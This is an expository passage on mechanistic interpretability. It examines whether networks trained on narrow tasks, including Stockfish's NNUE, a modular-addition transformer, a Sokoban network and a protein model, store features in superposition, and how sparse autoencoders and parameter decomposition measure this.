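Until 2020, Stockfish used a handwritten evaluation function like the one that supplied the concepts for AlphaZero. Its developers then adopted NNUE, an "efficiently updatable neural network" that Yu Nasu invented for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* explains that NNUE is small enough to run on an ordinary processor for every position the search evaluates, whereas Leela's much larger network needs a graphics card and evaluates far fewer positions.

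Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the first version of the network gained about 90 rating points over the handwritten evaluation function, enough to score 63 percent against it. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) puts the gain at around 80 points. The network learned from millions of positions that the engine had already scored by searching ahead. It has a value output but no policy output, because the search compares the moves.

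That official introduction doesn't give the network's dimensions. A detailed outside description, cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021), does. Each input is a yes-or-no fact that combines the square of one king with a piece on another square, such as "my king is on g1 and my knight is on f3". There are 64 king squares, 64 piece squares and 10 kinds of piece other than kings:

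64 × 64 × 10 = 40,960

The code reserved space for 41,024 inputs, but 64 of them are left over from shogi and never used. The network has one set of inputs for each player's king. At most 30 inputs per set are on, one for each piece on the board that isn't a king.

The first layer reduces each set to 256 numbers by adding up a learned column of 256 weights for every active input, plus a bias, and limiting each result to a range from 0 to 127. The network joins the two sets of 256 numbers, passes them through two layers of 32 units each, and outputs one score. About 10.5 million of its weights are in the first layer, and about 17,500 are in the rest.

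The sparse inputs make updates efficient. An ordinary move turns one input off and another on in each set, so the engine subtracts one column and adds another. A capture changes three inputs. A king's move changes every active input in its own set, because each one includes the king's square.

NNUE resembles the toy models more than Leela does in that each input's direction is a column of the weight matrix, so anyone can read it from the published network without training a probe.

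### How much 40,960 directions must overlap

With 40,960 directions in 256 dimensions, some must overlap, but how small could the overlaps be? The capacity formula from the toy models gives the answer. If all directions have length 1, the capacity of input i is

Cᵢ = 1 / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

and the capacities of all inputs add up to at most 256. The rest takes four steps:

1. The average capacity is at most 256/40,960, or 1/160.
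2. The sum in the denominator must therefore average at least 160 across the inputs.
3. Each sum includes a 1 from the direction's inner product with itself. That leaves at least 159, spread over the 40,959 other directions.
4. The average squared overlap is then at least 159/40,959, or 0.0039, whose square root is 0.062.

At least one pair of directions must therefore have an overlap of 0.062 or more in absolute value. For n directions in m dimensions, this minimum is √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))).

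An overlap of 0.062 is small for a single pair, but up to 30 inputs are on at once. If the overlaps were spread as evenly as possible and had random signs, the interference on a reading would have a standard deviation of about 0.062 × √30, or 0.34, compared with a signal of 1 from a present input. With a threshold of 1/2, about 7 percent of absent inputs, or nearly 3,000, would look present alongside the 30 real pieces.

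A better decoder could avoid most of these errors. Guo, Liu and Gore's formula for the critical width, E log(n/E), gives 217 for n = 40,960 features with E = 30 present. The formula is valid only up to a constant factor, so 217 is too close to the actual width of 256 to settle whether that width is enough. But the active inputs in a set all share the same king square. A decoder given this square has only 640 candidates to consider, and the formula then gives 92.

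The same calculation for BT4's transcoders, with 16,384 directions in 1,024 dimensions, gives a minimum overlap of 0.03. Unlike the NNUE overlap, which follows from the number of inputs in the network's design, this figure depends on the number of latents Lin and colleagues chose, so it isn't evidence about BT4 itself.

### Why the inputs are not 40,960 features

NNUE's first layer must have overlapping directions, but that doesn't prove that it represents 40,960 features in superposition. By the definition used earlier, a decoder would also have to recover those features.

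A layer can have far more inputs than dimensions without having superposition or a polysemantic neuron. Suppose its only unit counts material, adding 1 for each of the player's pawns, 3 for each knight or bishop, 5 for each rook and 9 for each queen, and subtracting the same amounts for the opponent's pieces. All 40,960 inputs would then share one dimension, and their directions would overlap completely. The unit would provide a passable score, but there would be no superposition, because no decoder could tell whether a reading of 3 came from a knight, a bishop or three pawns. The unit would not be polysemantic either, since a chess player would say that it has one meaning, material advantage, although thousands of inputs affect it.

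The trained network presumably keeps more than this, but it doesn't need to keep everything. It only has to output a score, so it can lose any distinction that doesn't affect the score. The engine also searches many moves ahead before it uses the score, so the search can handle much of the tactical work. According to cp4space, the network's input omits castling rights and whether a pawn has just advanced two squares, both of which the transcript-trained chess model needs to predict legal moves.

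The inputs are also redundant. Some can never be on, since a piece can't share a square with the king and pawns never stand on the first or last row. Excluding these leaves 38,304. More importantly, 704 inputs would be enough to describe the same positions, one for each of the 64 king squares and 640 combinations of piece and square. The network instead combines each piece's position with the king's, because a knight on f3 may be worth more when the king is on g1 than when it is on a8. If the king's position made no difference to a piece's value, the network could learn the same column for all 64 king squares, and its 40,960 inputs would then have at most 640 different directions. That is still more than 256, but far fewer than the number of inputs suggests.

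Comparing the columns of the published weights for the same piece and square under different king positions would show how many distinct directions there are. Training one decoder on the 256 activations would show how many of the inputs it can recover. Only the decoder test could establish superposition in the strong form, and it would need to use the activations after the network sets negative values to 0.

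Neither measurement would show what the units mean. Even if each input affected only one unit, each unit would respond to 160 inputs on average. But those inputs might all describe pieces near the opponent's king, which would give the unit one understandable meaning.

### Wider layers and ready-made conjunctions

Stockfish's developers have widened the first layer many times. The Chessprogramming wiki lists 45,056 inputs and 520 outputs per side for Stockfish 14. A developers' note reproduced by Next Chess Move, a site that tests development versions, records an increase in width from 1,024 to 1,536 (*Dev Builds » 20230531-0651*, 2023). In a later copy of the source code, the layer's width is 3,072.

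| Version | Width per side | Smallest possible value of the largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Early NNUE | 256 | 0.062 |
| Stockfish 14 | 520 | 0.044 |
| May 2023 | 1,536 | about 0.025 |
| Later source code | 3,072 | about 0.017 |

The last two values hold for any number of inputs between about 20,000 and 45,000. The forced overlap is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the width, so making the layer 12 times as wide reduces it by a factor of less than four. The growth in width suggests that the extra units were useful, but not necessarily because they relieved a shortage of dimensions. More units can also compute more, and the 2023 note connects the idea of larger networks with better training data.

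The developers also added "threat inputs" in November 2025 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949*, 2025), and the release notes for Stockfish 18 list them among the main changes. Each of these inputs is on when a particular piece on a specific square attacks another particular piece on a specific square. The version with these inputs was about 14 rating points stronger on one type of processor.

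Each threat input is an AND of facts about two pieces, and so is each of the original inputs, which combines a king with another piece. NNUE engines compute these ANDs in ordinary code and give each one its own input, which avoids part of the problem of computing many ANDs with few neurons. This takes little compute because the engine processes only the inputs that change. Because ordinary code detects the threats, a unit in the first layer may respond to a threat without having computed it.

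Later changes confirm that some of these inputs were unnecessary. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726* (2026) records the removal of all inputs for threats against kings. This made the network 13 megabytes smaller, and the new version passed two tests for a loss of playing strength. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, removed more redundant threat inputs and added inputs for pairs of pawns. Its announcement doesn't state the width of the first layer. The number of inputs has thus gone up and down with the designers' choices, which is another reason not to use it to estimate how many features the network represents.

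### Go networks also receive ready-made features

The same caution applies to Go, in which two players place stones on a board of up to 19 × 19 points and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, has a network with both policy and value outputs. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) lists the network's inputs, which include 18 yes-or-no facts about each point, or 6,498 on a 19 × 19 board, and 10 numbers about the whole game.

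Many of these facts go beyond the positions of the stones. They include how many empty points a group has next to it, up to three, and whether a move would catch the opponent in a "ladder", a chain of forced threats that ends in capture. Ordinary code works these out before the network runs, and finding a ladder can require looking many moves ahead. A KataGo neuron that responds to ladders might therefore be passing on an input. To show that the network had learned the concept, researchers would have to remove the ladder inputs, retrain the network and check whether it still had a neuron that responded to ladders.

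## Do networks trained on other single tasks share neurons too?

Single-task networks differ widely in how many features their tasks require. Adding two numbers requires very few, a box-pushing puzzle perhaps a few dozen, and modeling proteins at least several hundred. Clearly interpretable units are most common in the addition network and least common in the protein network, as we would expect if a shortage of dimensions causes features to share neurons. But researchers examined different kinds of units in these networks and used different tests, which weakens this evidence.

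### Addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. With 113 numbers instead of 12, the count returns to 0 after 112, so 50 + 80 gives 17. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on this task in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Its residual stream has 128 dimensions and its MLP layer has 512 ReLU neurons. The task has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the network trained on 30 percent of them. It first memorized those answers and began to answer the other questions correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

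The trained network represents numbers as angles. For a frequency k, it turns a number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. Its attention and MLP layers then add the angles of a and b using identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

The score of each candidate answer c is roughly a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over five frequencies w. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. The table uses 50 + 80 to show why the network needs several frequencies.

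| Frequency k | Value at 17 (correct) | Value at 25 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.395 |

Frequency 14 alone barely separates 17 from 25, but all five together separate them clearly.

Nanda and colleagues approximated each neuron's activation with a formula that combines sines and cosines of the two numbers, and products of these terms, at a single frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6 percent), one frequency explained more than 85 percent of the variance. These neurons also affected the output through the same frequency. When the team replaced all 433 activations with the formulas, the loss rose by 3 percent and accuracy did not change. The team left the other 79 neurons as they were, so this test doesn't show whether those neurons mix frequencies.

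As in Othello, whether a neuron looks polysemantic depends on the list of features used to interpret it. A neuron that follows a wave of frequency 14 appears to have one meaning only to someone who already knows that the network uses waves. The wave peaks about once every eight numbers, so someone who looked only at the numbers that activate the neuron might see 3, 11, 19 and 27 and conclude that it responds to several unrelated things.

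### Clean neurons with overlapping answers

The addition network also shows that neurons can be easy to interpret even when feature directions overlap. Its output depends on only ten directions in the MLP layer's activations, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues kept only these ten directions, the loss fell by half, and when they removed them, the network did worse than random guessing.

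The 113 possible answers therefore share ten dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the directions for 17 and 25 have a cosine similarity of 1.395/5, or about 0.28. The right answer still gets the highest score. If each answer counts as a feature, this meets both of Prieto and colleagues' conditions for superposition.

This network's neurons are mostly single-frequency, but its answer directions overlap, even though its residual stream has 128 dimensions, enough to give each of the 113 answers its own. The overlap is harmless because only one answer is correct at a time.

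### Does the frequency account hold up?

Nanda and colleagues report broadly similar results for networks with different depths, primes other than 113 and different shares of the data. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, extends the analysis to other group operations, a family of rules for combining two elements that includes modular addition. The MLP neurons in those networks carry information about both inputs and their product. Chan and Nanda also worked on the addition study, so this isn't an independent check.

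*Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes work by Zhong and colleagues (2023), who showed that networks can also learn modular addition through a different algorithm, which they called "pizza", or represent several algorithms in parallel. The 84.6 percent figure describes one trained network, so it may not apply to every network that learns modular addition.

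How cleanly a network represents a narrow task also depends on how it trains. The task and data stayed the same throughout, but the network did not use the five frequencies while it was only memorizing. Its weights became much more concentrated on a few frequencies late in training, when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorized answers. Without weight decay or some other form of regularization, the networks never learned the general solution.

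### Channels in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. For *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.29-million-parameter network to play by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results instead of showing correct moves. Its three layers run three times before each move, and their activations carry over from one move to the next.

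Each layer has 32 channels. A channel holds one number for every square of the grid and computes them all with the same weights, so it resembles a single neuron copied to every square. Like Leela's BT4, the network can therefore use the same feature on every square, so it needs only one for "the player will push a box left from here".

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined all 96 channels of this network by hand:

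| What the channel seems to represent | Channels |
|---|---|
| Future pushes of a box in one direction | 20 |
| Future moves of the player in one direction | 10 |
| The player's next move | 8 |
| Targets, in some cases also boxes or the player | 8 |
| Movements in two or more directions | 29 |
| No pattern that the team could recognize | 21 |

Of the 96 channels, 38 represent movement in a single direction. Another 29 combine directions, but these aren't necessarily polysemantic, because a channel that is active for pushes in every direction may just mark the squares on a box's path.

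Other channels separate two features by sign. The team's notes describe one that is positive where a box will move left and negative where it will move right. This is the arrangement h = f1 − f2 from the toy example with two features in one dimension. A similar channel in the 2024 study is positive on unsolved targets and boxes and negative on targets that already hold a box. Sharing a channel this way causes little interference, because the two features rarely or never hold for the same square at once. It is possible because these channels, unlike ReLU neurons, can take negative values.

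One layer of the network has enough channels for all the features that Taufeeque and colleagues used to check their labels. They used 17: five for what is on a square, eight for future moves of the player or a box, and four for the next move. The network also distinguishes moves in the next ten or so steps from later ones, but counting the eight movement features twice still gives only 25 features for 32 channels. A shortage of channels would therefore have to come from features that are not on this list, and there may be some, since 21 channels are unlabeled.

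The network also uses several channels for the same feature, such as six for pushing a box down. Information can travel only one square per step of the calculation, so copies in different layers let a plan spread faster. Separate channels for moves further in the future also prevent a conflict when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the first is complete.

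### How good are the channel labels?

To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues used a linear model to predict each channel's activations from the 17 features. The average correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.66 for the box channels, 0.51 for the player channels and 0.40 for the unlabeled ones. A correlation of 0.66 corresponds to about 44 percent of the variance, far below the 85 percent cutoff for the addition neurons. The team considers these correlations lower bounds because yes-or-no features can't reproduce the gradual growth of a plan.

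Interventions gave stronger evidence. By editing the box channels according to their labels, the team could change the player's move in 86 percent of cases. Editing the player channels worked in only 53 percent, partly because those channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box. These results confirm that the network uses the channels roughly as labeled, but a channel could pass this test and still have a second meaning.

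The team found the same pattern in four more networks trained from different random starts. They labeled a channel automatically if it predicted a particular movement with an AUROC above 0.95. Between 28 and 36 of the 96 channels in each network met this threshold, compared with 38 in the original.

### Did autoencoders improve on the channels?

In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues also trained SAEs on the 32 numbers at each square, with dictionaries of 512 to 2,048 latents. Every interpretable feature they found with the SAEs had a channel that represented it about as well or better. The table gives some of the F1 scores.

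| Feature | Best channel | Best SAE latent |
|---|---|---|
| The player moves left next | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| The player moves right next | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Target | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Unsolved targets and boxes | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Solved targets | 0.93 | 0.92 |

For the four directions of the next move, the latents scored about 0.06 lower on average than the channels. Linear probes that could combine all the channels scored about the same as single channels. This is good evidence that these features do not need an SAE. But it covers only seven features, all with clear channels, so we can learn little from it about the 29 combined and 21 unlabeled ones.

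In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained another network of the same design and used linear probes to read its plans. A probe given only the 32 numbers at one square could predict whether the player would push a box off it, and in which direction. Adding the numbers from neighboring squares hardly improved its predictions, so the network stores this part of its plan at the square itself. A probe can combine many channels, so the result doesn't show that single channels have clear meanings. Taufeeque and colleagues later found that such probes had also given weight to channels that only correlate with the plan, which made the probes less effective for changing the player's moves.

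For *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), researchers trained SAEs on the residual stream of maze-solving transformers and looked for latents that represent an open connection between two squares. In some cases, many latents were active for a single connection, which is the opposite of a polysemantic neuron responding to many features. The researchers speculate that one of the transformers had not fully separated information about positions from its representation of the maze. The SAE may also have split one feature across several latents, so the result doesn't show whether the network's neurons are shared.

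### One domain with a very large vocabulary

A protein is a chain built mostly from 20 kinds of amino acid. Protein language models learn to predict missing amino acids, much as other language models predict missing words. Their training data comes from one domain and uses a small alphabet, but it contains a vast number of patterns because proteins belong to many families, fold into many shapes and have specialized sites that bind other molecules.

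In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied ESM-2-8M, a protein model with 8 million parameters and six layers, each with a 320-dimensional output. They trained SAEs with 10,240 latents on these outputs, then compared the latents and the 320 original dimensions with 433 biological concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins. A match required an F1 score above 0.5 on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. The table gives the highest counts for any layer, with percentages calculated from them.

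| | Original numbers ("neurons") | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Units per layer | 320 | 10,240 |
| Units that match a concept | 46 (14%) | 2,548 (25%) |
| Concepts matched | 15 (3%) | 143 (33%) |

The best-known comparison, 2,548 latents against 46 neurons, exaggerates the difference because the SAE has 32 times as many units. The share of latents that match is less than twice the share of neurons that do. The number of concepts found is more informative, and it is nearly ten times as high for the SAE.

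Chance alone can't explain the result, although more units also mean more chances of a match. When Simon and Zou shuffled the network's weights and trained new SAEs, they found latents for individual kinds of amino acid but none for the more complex biological concepts. As in the board-game tests, the matches depend on what the network learned. The SAEs may still not have found the network's own directions, however. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points can score almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

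An experiment with glycine, an amino acid that occurs at every third position in collagen, adds some causal evidence. When Simon and Zou increased the activation of latents for this repeating pattern at one glycine, the model also became more likely to predict glycine three positions later. Latents for glycine in general affected only the position where they were changed. The experiment covers only a few latents and a very simple pattern.

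### Does the protein result show superposition?

Simon and Zou call the gap between neurons and latents strong evidence of superposition, but their "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, taken at each layer's output. These coordinates need not have individual meanings, even if all 143 matched concepts have perpendicular directions in the 320 dimensions. The test also counts a coordinate as active only when its value is high, so it would miss a concept represented by strongly negative values, as happens in some Sokoban channels.

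The number of matching latents isn't a count of the model's features either. One latent marks two positions in each example of a protein region that is hundreds of amino acids long. It is always right when active, but it covers only 1.1 percent of the region's amino acids, which would give an F1 score of about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore calculate recall by region, so the latent gets full credit for finding every example. This is a reasonable way to avoid penalizing precise latents, but it also lets many latents match different parts of the same region. For instance, three latents respond to slightly different parts of the binding site in kinases, a family of enzymes.

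The number of patterns the model seems to represent is a better reason to expect superposition. Swiss-Prot concepts account for less than 20 percent of the latents across all layers, but many of the others seem to follow describable patterns. Simon and Zou had the language model Claude describe 1,200 latents and then predict how strongly each would respond to new proteins. The median correlation with the actual values was 0.72. If the model represents more than 320 patterns that one decoder can read back, some of their directions must overlap. The 143 matched concepts are far fewer than 320, so the strong form of superposition is plausible here but not established.

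### What separates the clean cases from the mixed ones

The networks differ in almost everything that could affect the result:

| | Modular addition | Sokoban | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed features | 5 frequencies | 17 to 25 per square | 433 concepts |
| Units in a layer | 512 | 32 | 320 |
| Unit examined | MLP neuron | Channel | Coordinate of the residual stream |
| Test of meaning | One frequency explains over 85% of variance | Researchers recognize a pattern | F1 above 0.5 for a concept |
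| Units that pass | 433 of 512 | 38 of 96 for a single direction | At most 46 of 320 |

Across the three networks, the share of units with a clear meaning falls as the number of listed features per unit rises. That fits the idea that neurons share features when a layer has too few dimensions for them. But with only three networks, the pattern could easily come from differences in the units or the tests.

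The choice of units probably matters most for the protein model, because its coordinates, unlike the addition neurons and Sokoban channels, don't come directly after a nonlinearity. Applying the same test to the neurons in the protein model's MLP layers would be fairer.

The lists of features also have different origins. Nanda and colleagues first worked out the addition algorithm, then tested the neurons against the frequencies it uses. The Sokoban researchers wrote their labels after looking at the channels. The protein concepts come from a database that biologists compiled for other purposes. The addition neurons would have looked highly polysemantic if they had been tested against a list of ordinary numbers, and some of the protein model's units may fail to match the database's concepts for the same reason.

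## Does narrower training data leave a network fewer features to compress?

Narrowing the training data to one domain removes every feature that occurs only in other domains. This leaves the network less to compress only if the remaining domain has few features of its own, because otherwise rarer features can take up the freed space. The addition, Sokoban and protein networks can't show how often rarer features do this, since they differ in much more than their data. Several studies come closer to a direct test, but none varies only the breadth of the data and then counts features.

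### Features that never occur

In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, the gain from storing a rare feature is proportional to its activation probability, p. If p is zero, there is no gain, and a penalty on large weights would erase any direction the feature had by chance. A network trained only on chess should therefore have no features for French verbs, and the space they take up in a general network should be free for other features.

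*MetaOthello* provides some evidence that networks mostly skip computations that training rarely rewards. One of its networks was trained on Othello and on a variant called DelFlank, in which captured discs leave the board and players may move to any square next to one of their own discs. Some sequences of moves are legal in both games but lead to different boards, and these are very rare in the DelFlank data. Out of 20 million random DelFlank games, the researchers expected about 19,500 to be legal in Othello up to move 5, about 19 up to move 10, and at most one or so beyond move 12. On sequences legal in both games, layer 5 probes read the Othello board with about 99 percent accuracy and the DelFlank board with only about 67 percent. The network mostly did not compute the DelFlank board on these sequences, where training almost never rewarded it, but it still had directions for that board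 because ordinary DelFlank games required them.

The lower limit on overlap worked out for Stockfish's first layer gives a rough estimate of how much a shorter list of features would help. The table applies this limit to a layer with 512 dimensions. Its last column gives the typical interference on a reading when 30 other features are present with value 1 and the overlaps have random signs.

| Features stored | Smallest average squared overlap | Typical interference on a signal of 1 |
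|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 0.00193 | 0.24 |
| 5,120 | 0.00176 | 0.23 |
| 1,024 | 0.00098 | 0.17 |
| 600 | 0.00029 | 0.09 |
| 512 | 0 | 0 |

Removing nine tenths of 51,200 features barely reduces the interference. Most of the reduction comes when the remaining features are almost few enough to fit into the layer without overlap. The critical width that Guo and colleagues derived also hardly changes with the total number of features, since it depends mainly on how many are present at once.

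Restricting the data to chess wouldn't reduce the number of features in a chess position, since the position contains the same pieces and threats whatever else the network has trained on. Othello is a more favorable case because the 256 facts about the board, the last move and the discs it flipped fit into OthelloGPT's 512 dimensions.

### Rare features can still share

Narrowing the data makes the remaining features more common, which might remove the reason for sharing dimensions. If a domain makes up a share s of the general data, a feature that occurs only in that domain has its activation probability raised from p to p/s. Suppose that a certain chess motif appears once in 10 million general inputs, and that 1 general input in 10,000 concerns chess. Among chess inputs, the motif then has a probability of

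(1/10,000,000) / (1/10,000) = 1/1,000

It is 10,000 times as common as before but still rare. In the toy example with two yes-or-no features in one dimension, sharing the dimension was worthwhile as long as p was below 1/3.

The effect on sharing is smaller than the change in p suggests. Suppose a second motif is just as rare as the first and occurs independently of it within chess. The table shows what a network would receive in 10 billion general inputs and in the chess inputs among them.

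| | General data | Chess inputs only |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 10 billion | 1 million |
| Inputs with the first motif | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Inputs with the second motif | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Inputs with both | 1 | 1 |

If the two motifs share a dimension, they interfere on one input, and the network can represent the second motif on the other 999 inputs where it occurs. Discarding inputs about other subjects changes neither number, so narrowing the data doesn't change the balance between gain and interference for two features from the same domain.

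Narrower training data does remove the features that could share a dimension with the least interference. In a network trained on general data, the motif could share a dimension with a feature for French verbs, because the two would almost never be present on the same input. A chess network has to pair the motif with another chess feature, which causes one error per thousand occurrences.

Narrowing the data removes features that others could share a dimension with, which matters more for common features than for rare ones. A property of half of all chess positions is present in only 1/20,000 of the general data, where it could share a dimension with a common property of French text with almost no interference. In a chess network, most of the features it could share with would often be present at the same time. Narrow data should therefore make common features more likely to get their own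 dimensions, while rare ones can still share.

### What takes up the freed space?

Rare features that a general network probably leaves out may fill the dimensions freed by narrower training data. A motif that appears once in 10 million inputs adds almost nothing to the average loss, so a layer of limited width may have no room for it. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the rarest features gained directions only as the layers widened. Removing every subject except chess from the data should have much the same effect on a chess motif as widening the layer.

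Suppose a layer has room for 20,000 features, and a general network uses 100 of them for chess. If the network were trained only on chess, the layer could hold 19,900 more chess features. If 50,000 chess features would help the network predict moves, the layer might still represent 20,000 and be as crowded as before. If only 2,000 would help, it would represent only 2,000. Crowding therefore depends on how many useful features the domain contains, which can't be inferred from the breadth of the data.

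Othello networks trained on random games probably have few useful features to learn, because they gain nothing from computing more than which moves are legal. Chess has no such limit, and the many describable latents in the protein model suggest that proteins don't either. Narrow data could therefore remove the need to compress features in some networks but only replace general features with specialized ones in others. A network could also use spare capacity for copies of features it already has, as the Sokoban network does with its six channels for pushing a box down.

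### Why feature counts are hard to compare

The number of latents in an SAE or transcoder depends mostly on the researchers' choices, so it is a poor way to compare how many features a general network and a narrow one have. As a dictionary grows, its latents can split, in the extreme until there is one for every input in its training data. A larger dictionary for the general network would therefore produce a larger count even if both networks had the same number of features.

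Shi and colleagues define the number of features per dimension only for a fixed decoder, a fixed distribution of feature values and a fixed permitted error. Narrow and broad data have different distributions, and that difference alone can change a feature count based on R². Suppose a decoder reads the chess motif with a mean squared error of 0.0001. On chess inputs the motif's variance is about 0.001, so R² is 0.90 and the motif counts as recovered. On general inputs the variance is 0.0000001, so the same error gives an R² of −999 and the motif does not count as recovered. A fair comparison has to test both networks on the same inputs.

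The data used to train an SAE can also affect the result. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) shows in a toy model that SAEs mix concepts that often occur together, because this reduces the reconstruction error for a given sparsity. Different concepts occur together in narrow and broad data, so SAEs trained on the two could mix different concepts even if the networks were identical. The paper also finds that most of the widely used polysemanticity measures it tested fail a condition that a good measure should meet.

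Words with several meanings also make superposition harder to measure in language models. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compared how much neuron activity overlapped for the same word with different meanings and for different words with the same meaning. The same word consistently produced more overlap in nine transformers with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. A neuron that responds to both senses of "bank" may therefore just be detecting the word, although standard measures count it as evidence of superposition.

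Narrowing the data could make this kind of apparent sharing disappear without changing the network's compression. In general text, "fork" can mean cutlery or a double attack, so a neuron that responds to the word looks polysemantic. In chess commentary, the word nearly always means the double attack, so the same neuron would look monosemantic.

### Counting pieces of the weights

Parameter decomposition avoids one of these problems, because the count doesn't simply grow with the size of the dictionary. It divides a network's weights instead of its activations. Each weight matrix W becomes a sum of simple pieces, plus a small remainder:

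W ≈ u1v1ᵀ + u2v2ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how strongly the incoming activation vector points along one direction, v, and writes that amount along another direction, u. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied the method to 24 weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

For each input, a second network estimates which pieces the model needs. Training favors solutions that need few pieces, but also requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when the unneeded pieces are switched off or weakened in any combination. It tests random combinations and searches for especially damaging ones.

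This requirement discourages splitting. Suppose the method replaced one piece with ten near copies, each for a different context, and marked only one as needed at a time. Some permitted combinations would leave the other nine on, so the output could be up to ten times too large and the decomposition would violate the requirement. An ordinary transcoder has no such requirement, so it can split its latents freely.

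To check that this works, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the decomposition with half, one, two and four times the 38,912 pieces allowed in their main analysis. They counted a piece as live if it was active at least once per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). All four runs ended with 6,500 to 7,000 live pieces and about the same sparsity and accuracy. The researchers report the same pattern in every network they have decomposed. By contrast, transcoders trained with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents kept nearly all of them live.

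This is good evidence that the count reflects something about the network and the method rather than the room available. It does not show that the network has 6,500 to 7,000 features, for several reasons:

- **The pieces belong to weight matrices.** One feature may pass through pieces in several matrices, and a piece may act on a combination of features. Averaged over the 24 matrices, there are fewer than 300 live pieces each, although each matrix has at least 768 rows and 768 columns. The total therefore doesn't show that features outnumber dimensions.
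- **Some pieces seem to do two unrelated jobs.** Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of pieces that do one thing when the input points along v and another when it points the opposite way. Counting such a piece once would understate the number of mechanisms.
- **The cutoff matters.** The main analysis counts 9,972 live pieces because it uses a different threshold.
- **The decomposition is approximate.** With only the needed pieces switched on, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on how the researchers decided which pieces were needed.

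The count also comes from a model trained on broad text, with no matching narrow model for comparison. The team has decomposed a language model trained on a dataset of simple stories, but that model is also smaller, so comparing the two would not separate the effect of breadth from that of size. Decomposing two networks of the same size, one trained on broad data and one on narrow data, would be more informative, since a stable count could at least show whether narrow training leaves fewer separate mechanisms.

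### When narrow training fails

A network trained on narrow data may also have fewer features because it never learned the task properly. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) constructed a task in which this happens in *On the creation of narrow AI*. Each input has four switches and 64 other bits, and each switch controls four of those bits. If only one switch is on, the network must determine whether the number of ones among its four bits is odd. If all four switches are on, the network must do the same for all 16 bits they control.

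Of 40 networks trained on both the simple and the combined tasks, 27 learned the combined task within 2 billion examples. None of the 40 networks trained only on the combined task learned it, even after 2 billion examples. This is probably because a network first learns to answer for each group of four bits and then combines the answers. The narrow data contained the same 16 bits but no simple tasks from which to learn the intermediate features.

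Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and note that specialized networks often train well on data from their own domain. A smaller feature count would mean little if the narrow network also performed worse, so researchers should compare networks with equal loss on the task they share.

The same study tried to make general networks narrower by removing neurons. The researchers took networks that had learned two families of these bit tasks and removed as many neurons as they could while preserving performance on one family. They could often still recover some performance on the other, which suggests that both families used some of the same neurons. The amount of sharing varied greatly between random initializations. This fits accidental sharing, but because the two families are so similar, it doesn't rule out that a shortage of neurons caused it.

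Michaud and colleagues also removed MLP neurons from Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model, and trained it further on Python code. They could recover the lost performance on Python after removing as many as 80 percent of the neurons. This might mean that Python requires far fewer features than general text, but the study did not test how well an equally pruned network could recover on general text. With enough further training, removing random neurons worked about as well as removing those that seemed least important for Python, so the pruning did not reveal a separate set of Python neurons. The study also did not count features or measure their overlap.

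### Experts that see only some of the data

A mixture-of-experts network offers another way to study narrow data. It replaces one large MLP layer with several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each input to a few of them. Each expert learns only from the inputs it receives, whereas a dense network uses all its neurons on every input.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, added experts to Elhage and colleagues' toy model. They compared a dense network that stored 100 equally important features in 20 dimensions with networks that divided those 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network stored the most features per dimension, and the number fell to about one as the number of experts increased.

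Routing can reduce sharing by making features more common in the data an expert sees. In another test, which used ten experts, those that gave exactly one feature a direction free of overlap received 9.6 percent of all inputs but 17.9 percent of the inputs containing that feature. The feature was almost twice as common in the expert's inputs as in the whole data, which increases the error caused by sharing its direction. Features sent to different experts also can't interfere with each other inside an expert.

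The experts showed less sharing, but the dense network reconstructed the features more accurately at every level of sparsity. This gap in accuracy narrowed as the number of experts grew. Part of the reduction in sharing therefore came from the experts storing less information about the features, not only from having fewer features to compress.

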